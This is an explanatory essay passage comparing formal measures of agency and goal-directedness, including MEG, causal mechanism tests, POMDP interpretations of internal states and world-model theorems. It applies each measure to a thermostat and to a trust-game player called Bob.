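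MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much a goal helps with prediction, without comparing it to a device description. They take a utility function U and consider policies that pick better actions more often. For a single decision, the predicted probability of action d in situation s is

π_β(d | s) = exp(β · E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β · E[U | d′, s]),

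where β measures how reliably the system pursues U. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of the system's actual policy π is then

MEG_U(π) = max over β of E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/number of actions)].

This is the improvement over guessing at random, for the value of β that predicts best.

In their example, a mouse smells cheese on its left or right and moves towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also assigns probability 0.8 to that move, which gives an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing uniformly gives −0.69, so the MEG is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese has a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions. If we give Alice a utility function that depends on whether she invests, her MEG is 0.37 when she is active and 0.08 when she is passive.

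MEG can be as high for a policy that avoids an outcome as for one that pursues it. If Bob always keeps the money, his MEG for Alice being paid is 0.69, because assuming that he tries to prevent the payment predicts his behavior perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative for policies that do worse than random. MEG is always 0 for an outcome the system can't influence.

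They also tested MEG on a grid world where an agent has to reach a goal square without falling off a cliff. MEG fell as they made the policy more random. For optimal policies, it also fell when they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, because success at an easier task is weaker evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal.

Both methods use only a system's behaviour in the situations it actually meets. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that a goal may predict behaviour well in those situations and badly elsewhere. They also call MEG a measure of the *evidence* for goal-directedness, because it depends on which variables one examines. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) identifies conceptual and technical problems with their definition and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Orseau and colleagues would accept part of this, because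 they present their probability as subjective and dependent on the observer's background knowledge.

### Acting differently when consequences change

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define an agent, roughly, as a system that would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. They argue that observed behaviour isn't enough to identify an agent, using the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

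Their example is again a mouse, now in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes where it intends with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and on the left otherwise. Trying to go right gets the mouse the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and trying to go left with probability 0.3. If we change q to 0.1 and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it will try to go left. It will also try to go left if we keep q at 0.9 and make the ice so slippery that p falls below 0.5.

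To formalise this, Kenton and colleagues give each variable in a causal model a second variable, its *mechanism*, which specifies how the first depends on its causes. The mouse's mechanism is its decision rule, and p and q are the mechanisms for its position and for the reward. The test has two main steps:

1. Change one mechanism, hold the others fixed, and see whether the mouse's decision rule changes.
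2. Repeat this with some of the causal links cut, to find out why it changed.

If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to changes in p, so its position is only a means of getting the cheese. If its decision no longer affects anything, the mouse also stops responding to changes in q, so it was adapting because of its decision's effects. Kenton and colleagues classify a variable as a decision only if its mechanism adapts because of the variable's effects.

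The procedure provably identifies the decisions and utilities correctly under five assumptions. The most demanding is that every agent chooses an optimal policy after every change. The procedure also needs a way to inform the agent of each change, which is easier with people than with mice. If two agents have the same utility function, the procedure merges them into one.

A thermostat fails the test because it would still switch the heater on in a cold room even if we rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with its design process passes. Kenton and colleagues say the same about programs trained by reinforcement learning, whose policies usually stop adapting once training ends. They conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates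 them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) adopts their definition as a functional account of agency, rather than one based on conscious experience.

### Applying the test to Alice and Bob

Huang and colleagues don't apply this test to their model. The following is an inference from their definitions.

Suppose a new law fines people 30 dollars for keeping an investor's money. Bob now gets 10 dollars if he keeps the money and 20 if he shares it. An opportunist who cared about money would share, but the opportunist in the model still keeps it, because his guard for *share* is "never". Alice's behaviour is equally fixed, so an active Alice would still invest nine times out of ten even if every investment failed.

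The formal game leaves out payoffs, and the players' strategies and guards are constants that do not refer to them. Changing what an action leads to therefore changes the outcomes but not the players' behaviour.

Bob does adapt to one kind of change. Suppose a passive Alice started to invest with probability 0.9, like an active one. Bob would then learn nothing from her investment about whether she is active, so his belief that she is would stay at 2/3, and he would keep the money. But he would make the same switch even if his own action had no effect on anything. Under Kenton and colleagues' second step, his action still does not count as a decision, because he is responding to evidence about Alice and not to the consequences of his choice.

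The model thus records the results of deliberation but not how that deliberation responds to consequences. Like the thermostat, Bob fails the test on his own. The system passes if we include the modeller, who would presumably have written a different guard for the opportunist had they known about the fine.

The model can predict what Alice and Bob will do under the present rules, if its strategies describe them accurately. But it can't predict how they would respond to a fine, a larger investment or a guarantee, because the modeller has to work out their new behaviour for each change and enter it by hand.

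To pass the test without the modeller, Bob would need three additions:

- **Values:** a utility for each outcome that depends on his goals, in place of the bare labels *investor* and *opportunist*.
- **Expectations:** beliefs about what would follow from sharing and from keeping, which he updates when the rules change.
- **A choice rule:** a procedure that compares the two and adopts the better intention, in place of the fixed guard.

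We could take the investor's values from Kuipers's adjusted payoffs, under which he prefers to share. If the investment yielded 60 dollars instead of 40, the same adjustments for gaining or losing Alice's trust would make sharing worth 30 + 5 = 35 and keeping the money worth 60 − 20 = 40, so he would keep it. With the fixed guard, he would share in both cases.

The interactive POMDPs of Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi derive actions from beliefs and payoffs in this way, but do not store an intention. A model could do both by letting Bob calculate his best option, store it and act on it. The modeller would then have to solve a planning problem for each agent, which is unnecessary with fixed guards.

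The result also depends on which variables the model includes. Suppose a real Bob adapts his intentions to their consequences and then always carries them out. In a model with separate variables for his intention and his action, only the rule for forming the intention adapts, so the intention is the decision. If we leave the intention out, the procedure classifies the action as the decision. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on the modeller's choice of variables.

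### Reading beliefs into internal states

In *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, Biehl and Virgo (2022) start from the internal workings of a system, which they model as a *stochastic Moore machine*. At each step, the machine receives an input, moves to a new internal state (possibly at random), and produces an output that depends only on its internal state.

To interpret the machine as an agent, we choose a decision problem with hidden states and rewards. We also choose an *interpretation map* ψ, which assigns to each internal state m a probability distribution over the hidden states. This distribution is what the machine "believes" in state m. The interpretation has to meet two conditions:

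1. **Consistency:** if the machine moves from m to m′ after receiving an input, ψ(m′) must be what Bayes' rule gives when we update ψ(m) on that input.
2. **Optimality:** the machine's output in each state must be the best action for the decision problem, given the belief ψ(m).

On this definition, an agent is the machine together with the decision problem. The beliefs must be consistent but need not be true, so the definition doesn't depend on the machine's actual environment. It also doesn't depend on the names of the internal states, so it avoids the relabelling argument.

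An investor in the repeated trust game meets both conditions. Let his internal state record how often Alice has invested and withheld, and what she did last. After m investments and n refusals, ψ assigns odds of 2 × 3^m to 7^n that she is active, as Bayes' rule gives. For the decision problem, suppose that sharing gains him 3 points if she is active and loses him 7 if she is passive, while keeping the money gains him nothing. If b is his belief that she is active, sharing is worth 3b − 7(1 − b), which is positive exactly when b is above 0.7, so his guard is optimal.

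These points are not part of Huang and colleagues' model. Biehl and Virgo allow this, because the hidden states and rewards belong to the interpretation and need not exist physically. Bob can therefore be an agent under their definition and still fail Kenton and colleagues' test. Under Biehl and Virgo's definition, no part of him has to compare the value of sharing with the value of keeping, as long as his outputs match the result of that comparison.

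Consistency is a fairly weak requirement. The faulty calculation in Huang and colleagues' preprint, which leaves Bob's belief unchanged after Alice invests, is also consistent if we interpret Bob as believing that active and passive Alices invest equally often. However, the definition is very strict in requiring exact Bayesian updating, so it doesn't cover an agent that only approximates Bayes' rule.

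*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) also addresses what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, but it does so in terms of the system's outward behaviour, without reference to its internal state. Under that approach, an entry for Bob's intention could matter only through its effects on what he does.

To compare the thermostat with Bob, we apply Biehl and Virgo's definition to the thermostat. We let the hidden state be whether the room is cold, assume that the sensor is always right, and reward heating only when the room is cold.

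| Criterion | Thermostat | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Orseau and colleagues: does a goal predict better than a mechanism? | undecided, because both descriptions are about equally simple | undecided, because he has only two actions |
| MacDermott and colleagues: how well does a goal predict behaviour? | 0.69 for a comfortable room, the maximum | 0.69 for Alice being paid, if he always shares |
| Kenton and colleagues: would it adapt to different consequences? | only with its designers included | only with the modeller included |
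| Biehl and Virgo: do its states work as beliefs in a decision problem? | yes | yes, as an investor |

Bob doesn't clearly meet any of the four criteria better than the thermostat does. His beliefs are more complex, but the criteria don't require complex beliefs. Someone who thinks Bob's entry is an intention but the thermostat's is not would need a further criterion, such as Bratman's requirement that intentions shape other plans.

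### Many goals for one policy

If Bob always shares, he may want Alice to be paid, want both of them to have the same amount, or want her trust. Each goal makes sharing the best action, so his behaviour fits all three. *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) studies how to infer a goal from behaviour, and this ambiguity is a basic difficulty for any such method.

In the extreme case, the reward is constant, so every action is optimal and the reward fits every policy, including a random one. This is also a problem for Biehl and Virgo's definition. If any action that maximises expected reward counts as optimal, then every Moore machine solves a decision problem with one hidden state and a constant reward, and even a stone would be an agent. The definition must exclude such trivial problems to distinguish agents from other things.

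MEG handles some of these cases well:

| Alternative goal | Effect on MEG |
|---|---|
| The same utility function multiplied by 2 | none |
| A constant utility | MEG is 0, because the goal predicts only random behaviour |
| A utility function that rewards exactly the actions the system takes | MEG is maximal for any deterministic policy |
| Another goal that favours the same actions | both goals can have the same MEG |

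The constant reward makes every policy optimal but predicts none of them, so measuring prediction instead of optimality rules it out. The third case is more serious because it makes any deterministic system seem to pursue a goal. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by letting the analyst exclude the system's own actions from the utility function. They also mention the option of penalising complicated utility functions.

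The last case occurred in their grid world. When they enlarged the goal area, the optimal policy went to the nearest goal squares. The policy therefore also fitted a narrower goal that rewarded only those squares, and this narrower goal predicted its behaviour better than the actual reward did.

An experiment can distinguish between goals that favour the same action. Suppose we change the trust game so that sharing gives Alice 30 dollars and Bob 10, while keeping gives them 20 each. A Bob who wants Alice to have as much as possible will share, and one who wants equality will keep. In Huang and colleagues' model, a Bob with the intention *share* will share either way, so the experiment can't be used to identify his goal. The label *investor* doesn't specify his goal, and we couldn't infer it from any amount of data generated by the model.

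### What competence at many goals requires

We can learn more about a system from its behaviour if we give it many different goals and it does well at all of them. *General agents contain world models* (Richens et al., 2025) proves that if an agent meets a regret bound on a wide enough variety of simple goals, it must have learned a model that predicts its environment accurately. A regret bound limits how far an agent's performance falls short of the best possible.

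Planning finds a policy from a model of the world and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the goal from a policy and a model. The theorem by Richens and colleagues covers the third case, finding the model from the policy and the goals.

Suppose, for example, that a robot sends payments, each of which arrives with probability 0.95, and we want to test whether it "knows" this number. We give it a series of goals, one for each k from 1 to 20. Each goal can be met in two ways: press the red button and have at least k of the next 20 payments arrive, or press the blue button and have fewer than k arrive. At least 19 arrive with probability 0.74, and all 20 with probability 0.36. A robot that always picks the more likely option therefore presses red up to k = 19 and blue for k = 20. From this switch alone, we can calculate that the probability of arrival lies between about 0.92 and 0.97.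 With more payments, we could narrow the range.

The robot's choices contain this information whatever its variables are called, even if none of them stores the number 0.95. An agent that is competent at many tasks must therefore have learned something about its environment, and relabelling its variables can't change that. But *General agents contain world models* takes the agent's goals as given, so its theorem doesn't resolve the ambiguity about Bob's motives.

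The theorem depends on the tasks being diverse. A thermostat has many goals in one sense, because it can reach any set point between 15 and 25 degrees. But it uses the same switching rule for all of them, and we could not work out from that rule how fast the heater warms the room. The theorem also doesn't cover a system that does well at only one task, because such a system may have a good policy without a general model.

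According to its title, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that can't observe everything, such as Alice and Bob. The result's implications for an agent's internal organisation are less clear. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that the term "world model" remains ambiguous, and that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing one. A model extracted from an agent's choices need not be a separate component that the agent consults.

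The theorem does not apply to Bob as Huang and colleagues describe him. He makes one kind of decision, and his two goals are labels that select a guard. Even if his payments to Alice failed one time in twenty, or every time, Bob with the investor goal would still intend to share after her first investment. His choices therefore contain no information about what sharing achieves.
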